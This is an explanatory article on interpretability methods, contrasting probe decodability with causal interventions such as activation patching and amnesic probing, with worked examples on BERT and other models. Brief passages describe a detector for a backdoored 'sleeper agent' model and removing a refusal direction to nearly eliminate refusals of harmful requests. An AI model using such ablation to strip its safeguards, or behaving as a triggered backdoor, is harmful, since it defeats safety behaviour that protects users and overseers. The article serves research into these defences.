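# Correlational Proxies Mistaken for Causal Evidence in Interpretability Research

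## Observing a network and intervening on it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write its rules by hand. Training sets the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what the network does. Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate result, but none has a label explaining its role.

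Much interpretability work looks for signals inside a network that correlate with concepts people can name. A classifier trained on the network's activations may separate true statements from false ones, or a single unit may respond mostly to text about one subject. The network sometimes relies on such a signal to produce its output, but in several well-known cases researchers later altered the signal and the behaviour barely changed. Medicine and economics have long had the same difficulty distinguishing the causes of an outcome from its correlates. Interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can change any part of the network and run it again.

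### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes updates and adds them to the vectors it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token for a given input.

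Each layer makes two updates. Its attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much to take from the others, as shares between 0 and 1, and adds the resulting mixture. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", attention can carry information about the Colosseum to the word "in", where the model has to predict the next token. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), applies the same non-linear transformation to each token separately. After ten layers, a token's residual stream is its original vector plus twenty updates. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

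Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, but the architecture does not require it. Later layers also do not have to use everything in the stream. A researcher who examines a late activation may therefore find much information that has no further effect on the output.

### Five claims about one property

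Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a researcher suspects that the harmfulness of a request shows up in a model's activations and leads to the refusal. The researcher could turn that suspicion into five claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that harmfulness is decodable at some layer. To test it, the researcher collects activations for harmful and harmless requests and trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to tell them apart. If the probe beats chance on requests outside its training set, harmfulness is decodable at that layer. A stronger claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that changing the part of the activations that carries harmfulness changes whether the model refuses. Probing cannot establish this, so the researcher has to intervene by altering activations or weights and observing the effect.

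In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. They add that the set of components researchers identify is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

Activation patching means running a model on two prompts and copying activations from one run into the other. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which should yield "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run and checking whether "Rome" comes back tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether "Rome" is lost tests whether the clean activation was necessary. *How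 to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two imaginary circuits to show that neither property implies the other.

Suppose a component C produces the answer only when components A and B both supply their signals. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so the restoring experiment finds only C, while the corrupting experiment finds all three. If C instead needs just one of the two signals, restoring either A or B brings the answer back, and corrupting only one does no harm because the other still supplies its signal. Running only the corrupting experiment on this second circuit would make A and B look irrelevant.

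Real models contain something close to the circuit in which one signal is enough. Researchers have found attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that do little until another head is disabled, then take over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so disabling the original head would have shown less than a third of its normal effect.

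The last claim, that this is the best place to change the behaviour, matters most to an engineer, but it does not follow from the other four. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism can pass causal tests without giving researchers reliable control over the behaviour, and backup components are one reason. A component might also be indispensable for refusal but take part in many unrelated tasks, so that adjusting it would disrupt those tasks too.

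### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels to explain why some kinds of evidence cannot support some kinds of claims.

Associational questions concern what we can learn about one thing by observing another. For example, a shop can work out from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The probability of y given that we observe x is written p(y|x). Interventional questions concern what happens if we act, for instance if the shop doubles a price. Pearl writes the probability of y given that we set x ourselves as p(y|do(x)). The shop cannot answer this kind of question from old sales records alone, since customers may have faced different conditions the last time the price was high. Counterfactual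 questions concern how a single case would have turned out if something had been different, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his current salary and the two years he spent there. Pearl's rule is that we cannot answer questions at one level using only information from a lower level, however much of it we have.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to refusal as part of a larger scheme for matching interpretability claims to evidence. Let h be the activation at a chosen layer, and let y record whether the model refuses.

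The associational question is whether p(y|h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing the activation helps predict refusal. If it does, the researcher can claim only that refusal is decodable from this layer. For the interventional question, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, runs the rest of the computation, and compares p(y|do(h)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only route to refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. The counterfactual question is what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that it complied with.

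The distribution p(y|h) cannot stand in for p(y|do(h)) because an activation h can predict an output y without causing it. Suppose an early layer registers that a request mentions a weapon, and this feeds into both h and, by a separate route, the model's refusal. A probe on h then predicts refusal very well, but overwriting h does not change the refusal. The probe's accuracy could be exactly the same if h did cause the refusal, so telling the two cases apart requires intervening on h.

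A researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation altered, which nobody can do with a person's past, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this is not enough to answer a counterfactual question. They say a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed and how everything else would have responded, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional findings in counterfactual language. They even place necessity for a particular input on the counterfactual level, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda treat necessity as something patching can test. This disagreement is real, but many errors in interpretability occur at a lower level, where a researcher has only observed a network and describes the result as if they had intervened on it.

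### A network with two coordinates

A toy network gives a numerical example of the difference between observing and intervening. Its activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. The output y is the sign of h₁ and does not depend on h₂, but h₂ equals h₁ on 90% of inputs.

| h₁ | h₂ | Share of inputs | Output | Output after flipping h₂ | Output after flipping h₁ |
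|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | + | + | − |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | + | + | − |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | − | − | + |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | − | − | + |

A probe that reads only h₂ predicts the output correctly 90% of the time. The conditional probability p(y = + | h₂ = +1) is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. But if a researcher sets h₂ to +1 on every input, the output is still positive half the time, as it is with no intervention. In Pearl's notation, p(y = + | do(h₂ = +1)) is 0.5. The output changes every time h₁ is flipped and never when only h₂ is flipped.

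A probe trained on both coordinates would put its weight on h₁ and be right every time. But real activations have thousands of coordinates, a property may be spread over many of them, and the researcher may be probing a layer or token where the equivalent of h₁ is missing. Because probes are trained only to predict, any coordinate that correlates with the answer can receive weight, whether or not later layers depend on it.

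*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a full-sized language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers started with a probe that separates true from false statements in the model's activations. They decomposed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions (features) such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. They then ranked the features by how closely each one matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to it. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, against 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features did disturb the probe's own readout, just as flipping h₂ reverses the toy probe's prediction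 without changing the output. The match with the toy case isn't exact, because removing the probe-only features still flipped the model's output more often than removing random ones.

Information can also be easy to decode long before it has any effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that the expertise of a model's conversation partner was most decodable at layer 8. Intervening there did nothing, but injecting the same difference in activations past the network's midpoint recovered most of the signal, and the causal effect began near layer 36. This is consistent with information staying in the residual stream until a later layer uses it. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations that the model itself generated, so the layer numbers probably won't carry over to other networks.

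### What a correlational signal is good for

The 90% probe is still useful for predicting what the network will output, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what would happen if we changed h₂.

Many practical tasks require only prediction. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. They subtracted the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. The prompts could be as simple as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one set and no in the other. The detector had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Because the aim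 was to raise an alarm, they did not need to know whether the model relied on the direction this subtraction produced. Barez and colleagues also recommend probes as a low-effort way to generate hypotheses, which interventions then test.

A purely predictive signal is useful only as long as the correlation holds. Suppose the toy network is given new inputs on which h₂ agrees with h₁ only half the time. The probe's accuracy drops to chance, although the network's rule has not changed. Flipping h₁ still reverses the output on these inputs.

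In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used one direction both to observe refusal and to intervene on it. They found that three language models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. These rates don't show whether the models failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using only the widely used languages. An activation's score, its position along this direction, still separated harmful from harmless requests far better than chance in the languages with little text online. Harmfulness was therefore decodable in those languages, but that alone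 did not show whether the direction had anything to do with refusing.

To find out, they removed the direction from the residual stream while the models handled harmful requests in the widely used languages. Removing it at the most effective layer cut the refusal rate to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Adding the direction brought refusals back in many of the neglected languages, though it had to be added in larger amounts. Harmful requests in those languages started with lower scores, so they were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. Even after the addition, the models did not refuse some of them.

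## Why a probe can succeed when the model ignores the property

The probe on h₂ in the toy network predicted the output with 90% accuracy, although h₂ had no part in producing it. Probes on real models can succeed through the same kind of correlation. They can also succeed because the probe computed the property itself, because the input already contained the property, or because the model used the property at an earlier layer and it remained in the activations.

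### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) set out the standard probing method in their study of image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it and records the activation h at one layer. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W turns the activation into one score per class, b shifts the scores, and softmax converts them into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The researcher then compares the probe's accuracy on new examples with chance, or with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

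Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed along a network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The later layers can't contain more information about the image than the earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the one before, but they contain it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but a person couldn't quickly recognize a lion from it.

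Language researchers took up the method in the same years. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues designed ten probing tasks for sentence vectors. They wrote that if a tense classifier succeeds, the encoder "is storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates", which roughly means that tense can be decoded from the embeddings. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) went further. They took linear probes to reveal features that the network uses, and worried only that more complex probes might pick up unused ones. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) later collected what probing papers inferred from high accuracy.

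### Random labels as a check

A probe has its own parameters, so with enough training data it may learn the labelling task instead of reading the answer off the activation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this in part-of-speech tagging. Each distinct word in the vocabulary is assigned one of 45 tags at random, in roughly the proportions in which the real tags occur. If "dog" is assigned the preposition tag, every "dog" in the corpus is labelled a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them has to memorise them word by word. The control-task gap is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

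Their activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers and processes text one word at a time with recurrent layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

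The three probes perform equally well on real tags. But the large one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, didn't reliably widen the gap between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on arbitrary ones.

The check also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Linear probes did slightly better on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the wider gap, 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that layer use it to guess the tag. They also ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's basic word vectors. Probes on its activations reached 96.3%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on anything ELMo had learned about context.

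Researchers have disputed whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random task. The doubt seems fair, since a random tag depends only on the word's identity, which activations do encode.

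*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by inferring a state's position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

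A wide gap rules out memorisation as the explanation for a probe's success, but the model may still ignore the property. The toy probe on h₂ has a single weight and memorises nothing, yet h₂ has no effect on the output.

### Reading a correlate

Many English words nearly always belong to one part of speech. A probe can therefore predict the tag by identifying the word, even if nothing in the activation represents nouns or verbs as such. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes run a considerable risk of finding spurious correlations because activations have so many dimensions.

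*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tests the problem on a representation built to lack the concept. When the concept's label was unrelated to the label of the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, the chance level expected when the concept is absent. As the researchers made the two labels more correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose because it was using the main-task feature, although the concept was still absent.

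Researchers can't be sure that an ordinary language model lacks a concept, but they can break the correlation in the test data. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) trained probes to predict a noun's gender or number from the activations of three language models. Accuracy at the noun itself was nearly perfect. On test sets that included counterfactual sentences, accuracy fell in every setting, and sharply where the probe read the token that represents the whole sentence, so some of the original accuracy had come from whatever usually accompanies gender and number.

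### Properties the task never needed

Even if the probe does read the property itself, the network may have had no reason to use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless and then probing for it.

Their main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a network choose an answer. They built a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the unfiltered data. They then probed all the networks for tense and number, using sentences in which these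 did vary. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units, and no word associated with the property appeared in both its training and test data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising words.

For one of the four architectures, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9% after unfiltered training and 82.8% after training on past-tense data only (chance is 50%). Across all architectures and properties, probe scores after the two kinds of training never differed by more than three percentage points.

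Most of this information came from the input word vectors, which earlier researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense in the averaging network dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, the networks that could use tense and those that couldn't gave similar results, both above chance.

One weakness is that the filtering used automatic rules. Their tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only about 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably contained some sentences in other tenses. A second experiment avoids this by using pairs of artificial strings made of the letters a and b. The second string "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, which made the c irrelevant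 to the task. The network learned the task perfectly, yet a probe on its activations could still tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

Training did not reward the network for discarding the c. Smaller networks, which have less spare capacity, encoded it less well. The researchers also penalised the network whenever a second classifier could detect the c during training. At every penalty strength, a fresh probe still recovered the c at least 94% of the time, while task accuracy stayed at essentially 100%.

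A probe may also detect a property that the network has already finished using. Suppose a transformer computes in layer 5 that a subject is plural, uses this in layer 8 to choose the verb form, and never uses it again. A probe at layer 20 can still find the information if no layer has removed it from the residual stream. Altering it at layer 20 would not change the verb, because the form was chosen in layer 8, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores number. A probe's accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the property.

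### Measuring information and effort

One response to the trouble with accuracy was to ask what a probe ought to measure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, answered that it should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss is never lower than H(T|R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) never overestimates the information the activation carries about the property. A probe with lower loss gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the activation encodes the structure or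 the probe has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues called a false dichotomy. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

A model such as BERT, an early transformer from Google, almost certainly never gives two different sentences identical activations. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Even a perfect syntax probe would therefore teach us only about English, not about BERT.

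Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It yielded more about the grammatical relation between two words in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12%. This comparison plays the same role as a control task. According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the two criteria and found them almost equivalent.

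If the information is there anyway, what matters is how hard it is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020) measured this difficulty in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they both had a probe that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label would take −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags would take about 5.5 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

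In one version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses it to encode the next block, and Bob uses it to decode that block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. A second version directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and the two gave similar results.

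Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo's context-free word vectors to predict either real part-of-speech tags or random ones. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so judged by accuracy alone, the vectors encoded the random tags better. The description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

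Both measures improve on raw accuracy, but neither shows whether the model uses the property, because both depend only on pairs of activations and labels. Two networks could share their early layers, differ in their later ones, and receive identical scores even though only one used the property. In the toy network, h₂ supplies 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know the output, and the rule for reading it ("copy the sign") is very simple. Belinkov makes the general point that once researchers have collected the activations, the model's own task plays no further part in the experiment.

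How easily a probe can extract a property may still hint at whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models' predictions tended to follow the properties with short descriptions. He also describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. Amnesic probing, which removes a property and measures how the model's behaviour changes, later gave less encouraging results for other properties.

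### Predicting activations from properties

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting activations from human-readable properties with a regularised linear regression. They fit it with all the properties, then refit it without one set, such as syntax. The increase in unexplained variance (the share of the activations' variation that the regression fails to reproduce) is what that set contributes beyond the others.

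One study applied an encoding probe, which predicts a model's activations from a set of properties, to wav2vec2, a transformer that processes speech. Ordinary probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with all classes weighted equally. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which property shapes the activations more. Removing speaker identity from the encoding probe worsened its predictions less than removing either the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements. In a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, yet removing the sounds from the encoding probe there made almost no difference.

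The method also helps separate a property from its correlates. In both BERT and the speech models, removing syntax from the regression raised the unexplained variance even when word vectors stayed in, so word identity does not account for all of the syntax that ordinary probes detect in these models. Comparisons between different kinds of property are less reliable, because a property described with more numbers has more chances to explain variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, their measured contribution fell to about 57% of its former size. The regression can also control only for properties that the researcher included.

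Shen and colleagues state that the encoding probe is observational rather than interventional, and the toy network supports this. With both coordinates as inputs, the regression reproduces the activation perfectly. Removing either h₁ or h₂ leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, although only h₁ affects the output.

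## Amnesic probing: removing the information and watching the behaviour

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, which predicts words, to test, for instance, whether it relies on part of speech.

No single coordinate of an activation holds part of speech, so the researchers first used linear probes to locate it. Amnesic probing therefore starts from the same evidence as ordinary probing and then adds an intervention.

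### Erasing a property by repeated projection

Their erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed it to strip attributes such as gender from text representations, so that a classifier screening job applicants, for example, could not rely on them. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from the activations.
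2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. If W has a single row w of length 1, this replaces x with x − (w·x)w. The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when the newest classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that rate.

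One projection is rarely enough, because many directions can each carry part of the property. In one test, a linear classifier perfectly separated the vectors of male-associated and female-associated words before INLP, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, which Ravfogel and colleagues expected because INLP only guards against linear classifiers.

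INLP can also remove too much. Suppose a researcher wants to erase h₂ from the toy network, where only h₁ affects the output but h₁ and h₂ agree on 90% of inputs. The first classifier reads h₂ directly, so the projection sets that coordinate to zero. But a second classifier can still predict h₂ from h₁ with 90% accuracy, well above the 50% expected by chance, so INLP removes h₁ as well. The network is now right only half the time, and the researcher might conclude that it had been using h₂.

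### Two controls

Elazar and colleagues added two controls to catch this kind of error. One removes as many random directions as INLP removed. Any large change to an activation may hurt the model, so the loss of accuracy counts as evidence only if it exceeds the loss from random removal. In the toy network, removing two random directions from a two-dimensional activation also erases all of it, so the control would show that the experiment provides no evidence about h₂.

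The other control tests whether the erasure was selective, meaning that it removed only the target property. The researchers attached a vector of 32 numbers to each erased activation, with a different vector for each value of the property, and retrained the last step of the model. If the model had lost only that property, returning the correct label should restore its accuracy. A toy network that got h₂ back would reach 90% instead of the original 100%, which would show that INLP had also removed something else.

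Restored accuracy needs careful interpretation because the retraining itself raises accuracy. When the researchers attached the labels without erasing anything, BERT scored three to four points higher than it originally had. A full recovery therefore means about 97% or 98%, rather than the unaltered model's 94%.

### Six properties of BERT

The researchers tested six properties: fine-grained part-of-speech tags (45 tags), coarse part-of-speech tags (12 tags), dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object), named-entity labels (whether a word belongs to a name, such as that of a person or place), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

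The experiment erased each property from the activations of BERT's last layer, so it covers only the step from those activations to the predicted word. BERT received the complete sentence, including the word it had to output, which is why its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal | With labels restored |
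|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
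| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but not used. Probes detect them about 25 points more often than guessing, yet BERT predicted words very slightly better after this information was removed. Accuracy could hide changes in the less likely words, so the researchers also measured how much the whole probability distribution over words changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For phrase boundaries it was 0.01, the same as for random removal. For coarse part of speech it was 3.21, compared with 0.36 for random removal.

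Phrase structure might still matter elsewhere in BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers had already processed it, in which case the phrase-structure information in the last layer's activations is left over from that processing.

Coarse part of speech is the property with the best evidence that BERT uses it. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than five, and restoring the labels brought accuracy to 97.26%. When a mask replaced the target word, as in BERT's training, erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Without part-of-speech information, BERT predicted "rotate" where the sentence had "and", and "final" where it had "a". This pattern makes sense if part of speech helps BERT choose among the few words that can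 fill a grammatical slot, but helps less with nouns, where thousands of candidates share the same tag.

The restoration control is weaker in the masked version. BERT correctly predicted 56.98% of the masked words before any erasure, and 66.49% after the researchers erased coarse part of speech and then restored the labels. The label of a hidden word is a strong clue to the word, and BERT did not have that clue before. A gain from the clue could therefore hide damage that the erasure did to other information. When the word is visible, the label adds little that BERT could not already work out, so the control is more informative.

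### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues concluded from these results that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. They reported a Spearman correlation of 8.5 (p = 0.871). This figure must be in hundredths, meaning 0.085, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then, when there are no ties,

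ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Ranking the six properties from lowest to highest gives the following.

| Property | Rank by probe accuracy | Rank by loss in word prediction | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Phrase start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine part of speech | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Named entity | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/210, about −0.09. Ranking the properties by the accuracy that remains after erasure instead gives +0.09, which matches the printed figure apart from rounding. The p-value means that, if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 87% of the time.

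A high p-value does not show that the true correlation is zero, and six properties are far too few to establish that. With six items, a rank correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, according to a University of Washington table of critical values. That requires the squared rank differences to add up to no more than 4. An approximate 95% confidence interval around −0.09 runs from −0.84 to +0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong positive correlation between probe accuracy and importance, no correlation, or a strong negative one.

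The estimate is also fragile. Dependency labels contribute 25 of the 38, and the correlation across the other five properties is +0.6. Named entities distort the estimate too, because their probe has the highest accuracy in the table, but 86% of the words are not part of any name, so a probe that always answered "not a name" would score 86%. If we measure each probe by how far it beats always guessing the most common label, named entities drop from first place to last and the correlation becomes +0.77. On masked words, the same change moves the correlation from −0.71 to +0.71. If we keep raw probe accuracy but count only the loss beyond the random control, the correlation is +0.58. None of these correlations reaches 0.886 either.

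Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance, because INLP removed a different number of directions for each one, but a rank correlation requires such a ranking. Their narrower conclusion, that high probe accuracy does not entail that the model uses the property, is much better supported, since it needs only one good counterexample and the phrase boundaries provide two.

### When the erasure removes almost everything

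Dependency labels show the largest loss in the table, and Elazar and colleagues counted them among the properties important for word prediction. But to erase the labels, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, in 18 rounds of 41 directions each. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.31%. That is a drop of 82 points, compared with 87 for erasing the labels, so only about five points can be attributed to dependency information in particular. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 73.78%, so the erasure had clearly removed other information that BERT needed. The researchers acknowledged this and attributed it partly to the number of directions removed.

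On masked words, the erasure and the random control did equal damage. Both reduced word prediction accuracy to 4.67%, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 7.77. INLP ran for 20 rounds of 41 directions each, or 820 in total, which is more than the activation has coordinates. We would expect these results if nothing remained of the activation in either case. The output layer would then receive the same input for every word and give the same answer each time, which would be correct for about one word in twenty. By the researchers' own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses the erased information when a random control does as much damage as the erasure.

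Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. The results depended heavily on how many rounds INLP needed. With the word visible, INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech.

| Property | Original: erasure | Original: random removal | Repeat: erasure | Repeat: random removal |
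|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.05% | 12.31% | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Fine part of speech | 12.31% | 56.47% | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.92% | 89.65% | 72.95% | 90.21% |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted erasure. Only coarse part of speech passed the control. Fine part of speech had passed comfortably in the original experiment, which removed 585 directions for that property instead of 765. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds of removal to chance factors such as the classifiers' starting weights.

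The repeat also shows that the random control removes more dimensions than the erasure it is supposed to match. The number of directions is calculated as the number of rounds multiplied by the number of classes, but some of those directions overlap. Erasing 779 nominal directions lowered the rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent dimensions in the data, by 629, from 739 to about 110. Randomly drawn directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so 779 of them remove essentially all 768 dimensions. This doesn't restore the dependency result, but it means that a property could fail this control even though the model uses it.

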